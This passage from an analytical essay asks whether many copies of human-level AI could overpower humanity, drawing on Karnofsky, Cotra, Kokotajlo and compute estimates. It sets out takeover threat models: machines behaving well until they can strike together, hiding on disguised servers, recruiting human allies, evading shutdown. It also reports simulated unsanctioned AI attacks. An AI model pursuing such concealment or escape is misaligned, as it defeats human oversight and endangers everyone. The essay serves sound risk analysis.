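These statements may be consistent. The two companies may differ, and Kavukcuoglu may have been describing work done after the October report. Progress can also stay steady while AI contributes a lot, because research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research is getting harder too, help from machines may be keeping its progress steady. Still, an executive's remark in an interview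 is weaker evidence than a measurement, and METR's wide range of estimates includes a very small speed-up.

One company's models are improving at about the old rate and the other's are probably improving faster, so neither shows the slowdown we would expect if AI were already coming up against its makers' limits. The disagreement therefore matters less than it seems to for whether progress will stop, but it matters more for an intelligence explosion, which requires machines to do much more of the research than they do now.

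### Which skill comes first?

An intelligence explosion need not come before a takeover. AlexMennen pointed out in 2017 that the order depends on whether machines first become much better than people at building AI or at gaining power.

AlexMennen argued that skill at gaining power might come first because some tasks are much harder for machines than others. AI couldn't yet program AI well in 2017, so it wouldn't have been surprising if this turned out to be one of the hardest tasks for machines. An AI might instead discover a weakness in society that people had missed, or become much better than people at some other kind of engineering. It might also decline to build a more capable successor because it couldn't ensure that the successor would share its preferences.

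The evidence from 2026 weakens part of this case. Machines now write much of the code at AI companies and probably speed up research in at least one of them, so building AI no longer looks unusually hard for machines. But helping human researchers is still a long way from replacing them, and there is no comparable measurement of how good machines are at gaining power. METR's estimate doesn't show that an explosion must come first.

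How much it matters whether AI stops at human level depends on whether machines first become skilled at building AI or at gaining power. If skill at building AI comes first and improvement is rapid, human-level machines may exist only briefly before more capable ones replace them. Anyone worried about a takeover would then have to think mainly about superintelligence. If skill at gaining power comes first, or if progress stalls, people could have to deal with human-level machines, perhaps for decades.

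In that second case, AlexMennen expects power to shift more slowly, so several AIs, or even many, might gain a decisive advantage over people without gaining one over each other. A reader of the post added that if progress stalled at roughly the human level, companies would probably sell large numbers of such machines worldwide for different purposes. People would also have more time to notice a dangerous system and correct it.

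A catastrophe can happen with much less than the decisive strategic advantage AlexMennen asks about. Machines might become able to help kill ten million people before they could take over the world or start an intelligence explosion. In that case, the abilities of human-level machines would matter even if they stayed at that level only briefly.

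## What does human-level ability amount to once it can be copied?

If a program could do a job as well as a person, its owner could run as many copies as there were computers to run them on. Premise 4 is that human-level machines could be numerous, fast and cheap. Whether this is true depends on the price of computing and on how well copies can divide up work.

### What a copy has that a person lacks

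Every engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Training an AI model is also slow and expensive, but copying a finished model is as easy as copying any other large file, and each copy has all of the original's knowledge. Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies could also start from the same instructions and documents, and could exchange code and experimental records without years of schooling. He adds that they presumably wouldn't leave to start a competing company, as human researchers sometimes do.

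If one copy learned something useful at work, its developers could in principle pass it on to all the others. Today's models learn poorly from experience, so this advantage is mostly hypothetical for now.

Copies don't need rest. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so a machine that thought at human speed would do more than four years' work in one. It might also think much faster. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicting that a model will absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power, although the machines in that forecast are superintelligent. A million copies at that speed would do as much thinking as 50 million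 at human speed. They would still have to wait for anything that happens outside the computer, such as the growth of a bacterial culture.

Copies of one model might also want the same things. The blog post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* imagines a "supercolony" of emulated people with identical values, and suggests that they might be extraordinarily good at coordinating. This is plausible if they value some state of the world, such as an end to malaria, but less plausible if each copy cares about its own success. Even with identical values, copies that were each trying to make money for a different employer would compete.

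### Karnofsky's calculation

The best-known estimate of how many copies could be run is in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. The post starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Whoever trained the first human-level AI would therefore already have enough computers to run a great many copies.

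Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power such an AI would need. He assumed that it would arrive around 2036, and that it would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the total time for which the training hardware could run copies, if it spent as much computation on running them as it had spent on training:

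10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 320 million years.

Karnofsky rounded this to 300 million years, or several hundred million copies running for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who worked for Google or Intel, over 100 times the number in the American armed forces and reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. He considered this number a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could look for ways to run more copies on each one.

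This was a forecast, and Karnofsky chose its inputs to represent a fairly early arrival of human-level AI. Cotra's central estimate of the running cost was ten times his. The training run would also have been unaffordable in 2021, when a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost $10 trillion, around a tenth of what the world produces in a year. The forecast therefore depended on computing becoming far cheaper by 2036 or training needing much less of it.

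Cheaper computing doesn't change the number of copies, because it affects training and running equally. But if training takes less computation, the developer needs less hardware and can run fewer copies on it. With 10²⁷ FLOP for training, Karnofsky's method gives about 320,000 copy-years, a thousandth of his result. With his original training figure, but assuming each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run, the amount Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain, it gives about 32 million. With both changes, it gives only about 32,000.

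### The same calculation with recent figures

We can now use real models to estimate the compute needed for both training and running. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the model with the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It doesn't give a figure for the compute needed to run a model at human speed, but we can work one out from its October 2025 estimate, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*.

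Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. People think at about 380 words a minute, which Epoch AI converts to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day, or 8.3 tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100 billion and 600 billion FLOP to produce each token. A copy of GPT-5 producing tokens at the human rate would therefore need between 8.3 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, at most a twentieth of what Karnofsky assumed.

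Combining one company's training run with another company's running cost gives only a rough answer, but it shows how the numbers have moved.

| Assumptions | Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP/s) | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| Higher running cost | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| Smaller training run | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 320,000 |
| Grok 4 and GPT-5, high running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10¹² | 3.2 million |
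| Grok 4 and GPT-5, low running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 × 10¹¹ | 19 million |

The training run is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's, but the number of copies falls by a much smaller factor because each copy needs far less compute to run.

However, a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On a set of software tasks from METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, it would need between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person to do a day's work, and the figures in the last two rows of the table would fall to between 100,000 and 6 million copy-years. Chips are also less efficient at running a model than at training one, since they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and this would reduce the figures further.

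On the other hand, Grok 4 dates from 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use several times as much computation as Grok 4's did. The number of copies would rise in proportion only if the new models needed no more computation to run, and bigger models usually need more.

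A company can also run copies on computers it didn't use for training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware to do the work of about 7 million people on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. If each worker needed as much computing power as a brain, taken as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same hardware would support only about 100,000 workers. The higher estimate is better evidence about today's models because it is based on the computation they actually use. But it covers only tasks these models are good at, and a machine that could do everything a capable person does might need much more computation.

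The numbers for the whole world are larger. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves, could run on the chips that manufacturers will produce over the next two years. They based this on shipments of a fast type of memory whose supply limits AI chip production. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Even 171 million is below Karnofsky's several hundred million, although it covers every company in the world and his figure was for a single developer's hardware.

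Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. No country's workforce has ever grown nearly that fast. But Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. A company that wanted to use millions of copies itself would have to turn away customers willing to pay for the same chips.

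All these figures count copies of models that are not yet human-level, as Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work showed. Running a million copies of a model doesn't remove a weakness that every copy has. The calculations still support the argument because they show that the hardware for a very large workforce already exists, so a developer who worked out how to add the missing abilities wouldn't need decades to build it.

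### How quickly would the copies become cheap?

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. That is about a 13-fold fall each year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a doctoral-level multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

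Suppose the first human-level machine cost $50 an hour to run, about as much as a skilled employee. If its price followed this trend, it would cost around $4 an hour after one year and 30 cents after two. A budget that paid for 1,000 copies at first would pay for 169,000 after two years. Some of the saving comes from better and cheaper chips, so a company that kept its old hardware would gain less.

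But the trend may not apply to the newest and most capable models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared more than 21,000 posted prices for over 3,000 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length use more tokens, and this use grew faster than the price per token fell. The adjusted figure is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. It changed by 0.49 log points a year when Zhu left out benchmarks that models might have seen in training.

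These findings are compatible. Roodman asked how cheaply someone could buy a fixed level of ability, such as last year's best. Zhu's price per task reflects what buyers pay as they move to models that do more reasoning. The first human-level machine would be a new model of this kind, so it could be expensive at first and become cheap later.

A human-level AI could also be slow. A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* expects someone to spend enormous sums on training one long before it can run at a reasonable speed. Another imagines computers that reach human intelligence but think fifty times more slowly than people for decades. Such a machine would take nearly a year to do a week's thinking. Costs have fallen so fast that this slowness seems unlikely to last, but the definition of human-level AI doesn't exclude it. Premise 4 is therefore more likely to hold a few years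 after the first human-level machine starts work than on its first day.

### How much faster is a project with a million workers?

Suppose a research project would take one person 20 weeks. Nineteen weeks of the work could be divided among any number of people, but the other week consists of steps that each depend on the result of the step before. With *N* workers, the project takes 1 + 19/*N* weeks. Nineteen workers would finish in two weeks, ten times as fast as one person, and 1,900 workers would finish in 1.01 weeks. No number of workers could finish in less than a week, so adding workers could never make the project more than 20 times as fast.

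This is an example of Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *s* of the work is sequential, the greatest possible speed-up with *N* workers is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*),

which gets closer and closer to 1/*s* as *N* grows. When 5% of the work is sequential, 1/*s* is 20.

Fast copies can do better than this if the sequential steps consist of thinking. A machine that thinks ten times as fast as a person could get through the final week in less than a day, but not if that week was needed for growing cells or testing an engine.

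The law also applies only within a single project. A million copies could answer a million customers or search a million programs for security flaws without waiting for each other. Extra copies speed up this kind of work almost in proportion to their number, but they do very little to speed up a long chain of reasoning.

Research comes somewhere between the two. Trammell explains that if we double everything a factory uses, we can at least make twice as many goods. But if we double the number of researchers, they may make the same discovery twice, and the second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. His example is a factory that makes robots, where engineers are trying to double productivity. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds, so they won't finish in ten minutes no matter how many engineers join them.

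Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets people or machines divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, since engineers could test many changes at once. Another is the software Anthropic has developed to run teams of AI agents. The technology available at any given time limits how many researchers can do useful work on a problem, and researchers beyond that limit add little. He expects replacing human researchers with copies would raise the limit considerably, because copies are easier to coordinate, but the limit would still be finite.

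This matters most for predictions of explosive growth. Economists' standard models assume that adding researchers speeds up progress without limit. Trammell argues that once machines do the research, the outcome also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of machine researchers, the usual prediction is unaffected. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it is slower still, growth may speed up without accelerating indefinitely. He still thinks an explosion of technology will probably follow, but writes that researchers have barely studied how strong this limit on parallel research is. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and observing when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

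### Could anyone manage them?

A more practical difficulty is finding work for all the copies. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would have no job descriptions or departments ready for them. Much of what companies sell also requires more than office work. A new medicine needs clinical trials, official approval and a factory, and a hundred million extra chemists wouldn't make the patients in those trials recover any faster.

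The machines could do much of the managing themselves, since management is intellectual work that capable people do remotely. No employer has ever organised hundreds of millions of people, but the world economy coordinates billions through prices and contracts, with nobody in charge. Copies could sell their services in the same way.

Karnofsky's comparison with the world's working-age population is a reasonable measure of how much work the copies could do, but a much less reliable measure of how large a single organised force they would form. A hundred million copies might be spread across a million firms, as human workers are, with different customers and different tasks. They wouldn't be acting as one group unless something made them work together.

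### Copies make the same mistakes

People often catch each other's errors because they have different experience and ways of thinking. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a serious flaw in a plan 10% of the time. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the reviewers are copies that all miss the same flaws, the chance is still one in ten, however many copies there are.

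Copies are not quite as limited as this, because they can start from different information and their outputs partly depend on chance. Still, Trammell considers the similarity between copies of today's models a severe limitation. He writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, this similarity could hold them back, because a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

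Developers could make copies more varied by training them further in different ways, and Trammell thinks that teams of machines could eventually be more diverse than teams of people. But this might weaken another advantage of copies, their shared goals, because the more differently developers train them, the less certain it is that they will all keep those goals. People who want the same thing can think very differently about how to get it, so a varied population with a common aim is possible, but copying alone wouldn't produce one.

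Shared weaknesses would also make a population of copies less robust. A trick that fools one copy would probably fool most of them, and a fault in the original would appear in every copy at once. Human populations are harder to defeat this way, though they are also harder to organise.

### Is this superintelligence by another name?

Some readers think the argument violates its own premise here. The machines are supposed to be no smarter than people, but there are hundreds of millions of them, thinking at many times human speed and sharing everything they know. A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* says this amounts to all of humanity put together with perfect coordination, "which is literally a superintelligence".

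The commenter may well be right by Bostrom's definitions. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. The assumption of no further growth rules out only quality superintelligence, because it still allows machines to become faster and more numerous.

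Chalmers uses "intelligence" more narrowly, treating it as separate from speed. In his terms, a machine that only becomes faster does not become more intelligent, so a fast copy of a capable person's mind is only as intelligent as that person.

Bostrom and Chalmers don't disagree here about what such machines could do, but the argument depends on how people could come to have them. A quality superintelligence requires a person or machine to discover how to build a better mind, while a large population of copies requires only chips, electricity and a model that already works. Someone who doesn't find the intelligence explosion credible therefore needs a separate reason to reject the population. The commenter's complaint is still fair as a warning about language, because "merely human-level" understates the position of a developer with 50 million tireless experts.

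The word "collective" also covers some doubtful cases. A crowd does best on problems that its members can split up and check separately. A thousand ordinary chess club players would probably lose to Magnus Carlsen even with plenty of time to discuss each move. If a task needed an idea that no capable person could ever have, adding more human-level machines wouldn't help.

There is also a version of explosive growth that the assumption doesn't exclude. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that human-level machines take over the work of designing them. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the next one takes only a year. The one after that takes six months, and so on. The total time is

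2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which point speed would in theory be infinite. No machine in this story ever has a thought that a person couldn't have had. Chalmers notes that physical laws would stop the process somewhere, though perhaps far beyond human speed.

Amdahl's law suggests that it would slow down much earlier. If building factories and making the chips takes one of the first two years, faster designers can't shorten that year by thinking. Every later doubling would then take at least a year, and speed would grow steadily instead of exploding. The machines could try to improve manufacturing too, but they would have to test their improvements in real factories. Karnofsky's suggestion that copies would find ways to run still more copies depends less on factories, because better software can take effect on existing chips. But it also depends on how well research divides among many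 researchers, which is the limit Trammell describes.

The argument for catastrophic risk depends on there being enough capable workers to do something dangerous, not on either of these feedback loops. That number may be far smaller than Karnofsky's hundreds of millions. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its height and produced the first nuclear weapons in about three years. But most of them built and operated enormous plants, which copies on a server couldn't do without robots or human help.

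## Could a large population of human-level machines overpower humanity?

Premise 5 is that human-level machines, acting together, could overpower humanity or do catastrophic harm. Overpowering humanity would be the harder of the two. Whether machines could do it is a separate question from whether they would try, so we can assume for now that a large population of them is hostile.

Karnofsky makes the same supposition on Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and then considers who would win. He defines defeat as the machines being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

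The machines wouldn't have to kill everyone to overpower humanity, since keeping people permanently under guard would also count. A scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would not be easy for AI to make humanity extinct. That may be right, but it doesn't rule out this kind of defeat.

### Karnofsky's argument

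Bostrom and others had imagined a takeover by a machine far more capable than any human, which could out-plan everyone and invent overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky thinks human-level machines could win without such abilities if they came to outnumber people and control more resources. Copies of these machines might have the skills of well-paid scientists, programmers or financial traders, and could use their earnings to run more copies until they had an economy at least as large as the human one.

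He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. We would have good reason to worry about these people, even if none was cleverer than we are or could ever visit Earth.

In Karnofsky's scenario, people give the machines most of their power. Companies use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and eventually let it operate vehicles, robots and weapons. The hostile machines mostly behave well during this period, and their numbers and responsibilities grow. Meanwhile, they look for human allies, money and computers that nobody can switch off. They fight openly only when enough of them can act together that they expect to win.

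Karnofsky doubts that using very little human-level AI would make the world safer. Such a world would have a great deal of computing power that could run more copies of an AI, so a single AI that escaped might multiply with little competition.

The argument moves too quickly from the machines earning money to the machines controlling it. If a hundred million copies do valuable work, the income goes to the companies that run them. To control any of it, the machines would have to divert it without the owners noticing, or persuade the owners to spend it as the machines wished. A large machine workforce makes this easier.

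In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) imagines a similar population, a "country of geniuses" with 50 million inhabitants, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. But his geniuses are well above human level, so his estimate doesn't apply to machines that are only as capable as skilled people. South Korea also has about 50 million inhabitants, and it isn't expected to take over the world. The machines' main advantage over South Korea would be that they already worked inside companies and armed forces around the world.

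### Machines without bodies

Software has no body, so it can't carry a rifle or guard a prison by itself. Karnofsky replies that machines could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and pay for other things they needed. This is a good reply, because powerful people also rely on others for physical work, as heads of state rely on soldiers to fight wars.

It is less clear how the machines would keep themselves running. They need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people currently operate the power stations, mines and factories that provide them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone at which this dependence would end, when a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without any human help. She thinks AI could plausibly reach it within five to ten years.

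No major part of the economy is close to this yet. Cotra points out on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all human workers from any major sector would still reduce its output to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farming far more productive, but if nobody did farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics, disagree about how soon AI will stop needing humans. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee thinks the chance of this within 20 years is less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

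Lee's main reason is that robots are still much worse than human bodies at delicate work, and they wear out. A person can work for 30 years, while a robot may have to go back to the factory when a motor in its elbow fails. He also doubts that machines would have all the knowledge they needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the equipment and the textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. This example is especially relevant to human-level machines because the people trying to restart the factories would have human intelligence too.

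Cotra replies that poor software holds robots back more than poor bodies do, and that companies have strong financial reasons to train AI for work in chip factories. But her forecast also relies on AI becoming much more intelligent. Assuming no further growth rules out most of that increase, so Lee's slower forecast is the better guide in that case.

As long as the machines depended on people, killing everyone would destroy the machines too, but they might still be able to rule. Lee accepted that an AI could in theory run a society by giving instructions to people who wore cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra asked whether a thousand people might be enough. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, since workers are needed at every mine and telephone pole. He also doubted that people would tolerate being ruled this way.

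Many governments have used police and soldiers to rule people who hated them and whose labour they needed. Until capable robots existed, the machines would need human police and soldiers to do the same, and would have to keep them loyal.

### Could people switch them off?

Karnofsky agrees that hostile machines would be in a weaker position because people could shut down their servers. If the machines' intentions became obvious while most of them were running in a few places, people could attack those places or cut off their power. The machines would therefore need a base. This might officially belong to human allies, or be a company's own servers, which the company believed were doing ordinary work. If the machines then built up enough weapons, people might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

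To do this in secret, the machines would need to be good at defeating computer security. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that there was no security team to stop them and that a setup error gave them a head start. Hostile machines would have a harder task, because they would have to stay hidden for months or years from people looking for intruders.

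If the machines did spread, stopping them could cause a great deal of harm. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic responses to an AI that has spread around the world: shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and using specialised AI against it. A Vox article about this research notes that leading models already run across several data centres, and that shutting down a rogue AI might mean shutting down much of the internet.

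Governments might also be slow to agree on what they were fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that a rogue AI had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. However, the organisers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise is evidence about how officials might react, but not about whether an AI could spread that far.

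A large population would also be harder to hide than a few copies. The most capable models run on specialised chips with a lot of fast memory, and most of these chips are in large data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. A handful of escaped copies might survive for a long time on rented machines. Millions would need thousands of chips, the electricity to run them, and probably money to pay for them. Shutting down servers is therefore a poor way to eliminate every hostile copy, but it could keep their numbers far below what they would need to overpower humanity.

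### Would rival AIs keep each other in check?

Many companies and governments own AI systems, so if one system turned hostile, the others might stop it. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about new military technology. He thinks it fails if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate against them. In that case, he argues, the relevant comparison is between the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans.

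His reply depends heavily on that condition. If a fifth of the world's machines are hostile and the rest work loyally for people, the hostile machines face four times as many machines of similar ability, as well as eight billion humans. If all the machines are hostile and cooperate, humans have no machines on their side. Assuming that a large population is hostile doesn't settle which of these situations we are in.

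The first is more likely if no developer is far ahead. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom, argues that a rogue agent's chance of taking control depends mostly on its abilities relative to those of other agents, not on its absolute abilities. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind the best models by 6 to 10 months, and later tests showed a smaller gap. It warned that the gap might not stay small, because the leading models had since made a sudden advance in hacking. If it does, a hostile system will usually have competent opponents.

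But those opponents might share its faults. AI companies use similar training methods, so a method that accidentally produced hostile machines at one company could do the same at others. The machines could still have different goals, and then each group would have to consider that a rival it helped to defeat humanity might be no easier to live with than humans had been.

Copies of a single model could cooperate more easily. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* points out that large corporations struggle to keep big conspiracies secret, and thinks an AI would have no such trouble coordinating with itself. This overlooks that investigators could copy a suspect machine and question it a thousand times under different conditions, which they can't do with a human suspect. If any copy revealed the plan, it would expose all the others.

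Competition between states could make matters worse. A government that worries about hostile AI may still put AI in charge of its drones and air defences because it expects its enemies to do so. The balance of power would then protect people from a single hostile system, but machines as a whole would have more control over weapons.

### Would people notice in time?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but doubts that people could always stop it in time. He says that civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, yet people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together and win. He also imagines occasional incidents in which AI systems cause trouble but people keep using AI.

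In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The simulated attacks did no damage and don't show that the model was planning a takeover. But people can easily get used to warnings like this, especially if each incident has an innocent explanation and the technology makes a lot of money.

On the other hand, waiting for the right moment to act requires a lot of discipline. Every copy has to behave well until then, and the machines have to recognise the moment without openly discussing it. Human rebels often fail at this because they overestimate their support, or because one group attacks before the others are ready and the government arrests the rest. Machines with only human judgement would presumably make such mistakes too. Copies of the same model might also all make the same mistake, which would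 be disastrous for them if it led them to act too soon.

### Has anyone tried?

No clever individual has ever conquered the world, which might suggest that human-level intelligence isn't enough. Readers of *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* debated how reassuring this sort of record is. One commenter thought a machine with the abilities of an ambitious, charismatic and methodical person, but with very inhuman motives, could plausibly kill everyone, even without copying or improving itself. Few people, if any, have patiently tried to wipe out humanity, so there are no failures to reassure us. The commenter added that such a person would become more dangerous every year as biotechnology and other technologies advanced.

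Another reader replied that many people have tried to wipe out some part of humanity, and very few have succeeded. A third answered that the few successes should count for more than the many failures, and that they are a reason for pessimism.

The third reader is right if the question is whether such a thing can happen, since one success proves that it can. An estimate of how likely it is has to count the failures too. The successes are also weak evidence of what intelligence can do by itself, because people who destroyed whole groups generally had a state or an army behind them, and their victims were much weaker.

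Karnofsky has in mind something closer to conquest than to extinction, and history records many attempts at conquest but almost none at human extinction. Napoleon and Hitler each controlled most of continental Europe until a coalition of other powers defeated them. Their defeats support the view that rivals tend to unite against anyone who becomes too strong.

But Napoleon was one man, so he couldn't be in Spain and Russia at once and had to rely on marshals who could desert him. A machine population could put a copy of the same machine in every post. Groups of people who overpowered other groups of equal intelligence are therefore better evidence of what such a population might achieve.

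### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo discusses three such conquests.

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had over 200,000. He took the emperor hostage, lost control of the city and had to fight his way out, then returned with a much larger army and captured it in 1521.
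- **Francisco Pizarro** entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed and captured its emperor, and the Spanish then ruled through puppets while they put down rebellions. They took until 1572 to gain complete control.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** set out to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He had largely succeeded by 1513, although some of his opponents had more cannons and gunpowder than he did.

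Kokotajlo thinks better technology was only part of the explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and the training to use them would have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the Europeans also had more experience with this kind of conquest and were better at diplomacy and strategy. They found local allies, exploited local conflicts and knew when they could get away with breaking a promise. He concludes that a small force with modest advantages can occasionally conquer a large region, so an AI might not need godlike abilities to take over the world.

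Some readers objected that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success, as Jared Diamond argues in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. Smallpox killed many people in Mexico during the war, and an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that Cortés took the emperor hostage before smallpox struck, that smallpox also killed Cortés's local allies, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read some history books and hadn't changed his overall opinion. But even if disease wasn't the main cause, it helped create the disorder that the Spanish exploited in America.

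The story of Spanish cunning also needs some caution, because much of it comes from Spanish writers who had reasons to exaggerate how easily they outwitted their enemies. Gardiner explains in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, that the conquerors' letters and memoirs presented the invasion as a just war and the native people as childlike.

At the final battle for Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so the Spanish made up only about 1% of his army. The people of Tlaxcala, a city that resented Aztec power, may have seen this as their own war, with useful foreign help. They learned later that the Spanish would break their treaties and rule everyone.

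For AI, the closest parallel would be a conflict between human groups in which one relied heavily on machines. Kokotajlo suggests that people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and that the advisers might end up as the real rulers. This seems more plausible than a war of all machines against all humans, because the machines don't have to win by themselves. It also avoids the problem Karnofsky discusses, that machines lack bodies, because the winning side has plenty of human soldiers.

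The comparison has limits. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, but other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. No American army could reach Spain, whereas the machines would run on computers that governments could seize. Cortés also conquered only Mexico, which is a much smaller feat than overpowering all of humanity. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay asked why small groups don't take over more countries today, and suggested that international law or the leading nations might punish them if they tried.

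Machines would start with more knowledge of their opponents than Cortés, who knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, including much about politics, war and people's grievances.

### How much difference would a small lead make?

AlexMennen considers containment (limiting what a machine can reach and do) pretty much hopeless after an intelligence explosion. Without an explosion, the machines would have a smaller lead, so containment would be more likely to work, and any advantage they gained over people would probably be less decisive.

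This applies even more strongly to machines that never exceed human ability. People overseeing such machines may make mistakes, but they can understand the machines' plans and, given enough time, check their work. Other machines can help with the checking. AlexMennen adds that if abilities don't increase suddenly, the danger may be easier to predict and therefore easier to deal with at the last minute.

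Readers of the post thought people might also become harder to defeat. One suggested that people who worked closely with machines, or connected computers to their brains, could keep up with AI for a significant time. Another argued that an AI would have to be considerably superhuman to beat strategists helped by narrower AI programs, and that reaching that level without an intelligence explosion would take a great deal of time and resources.

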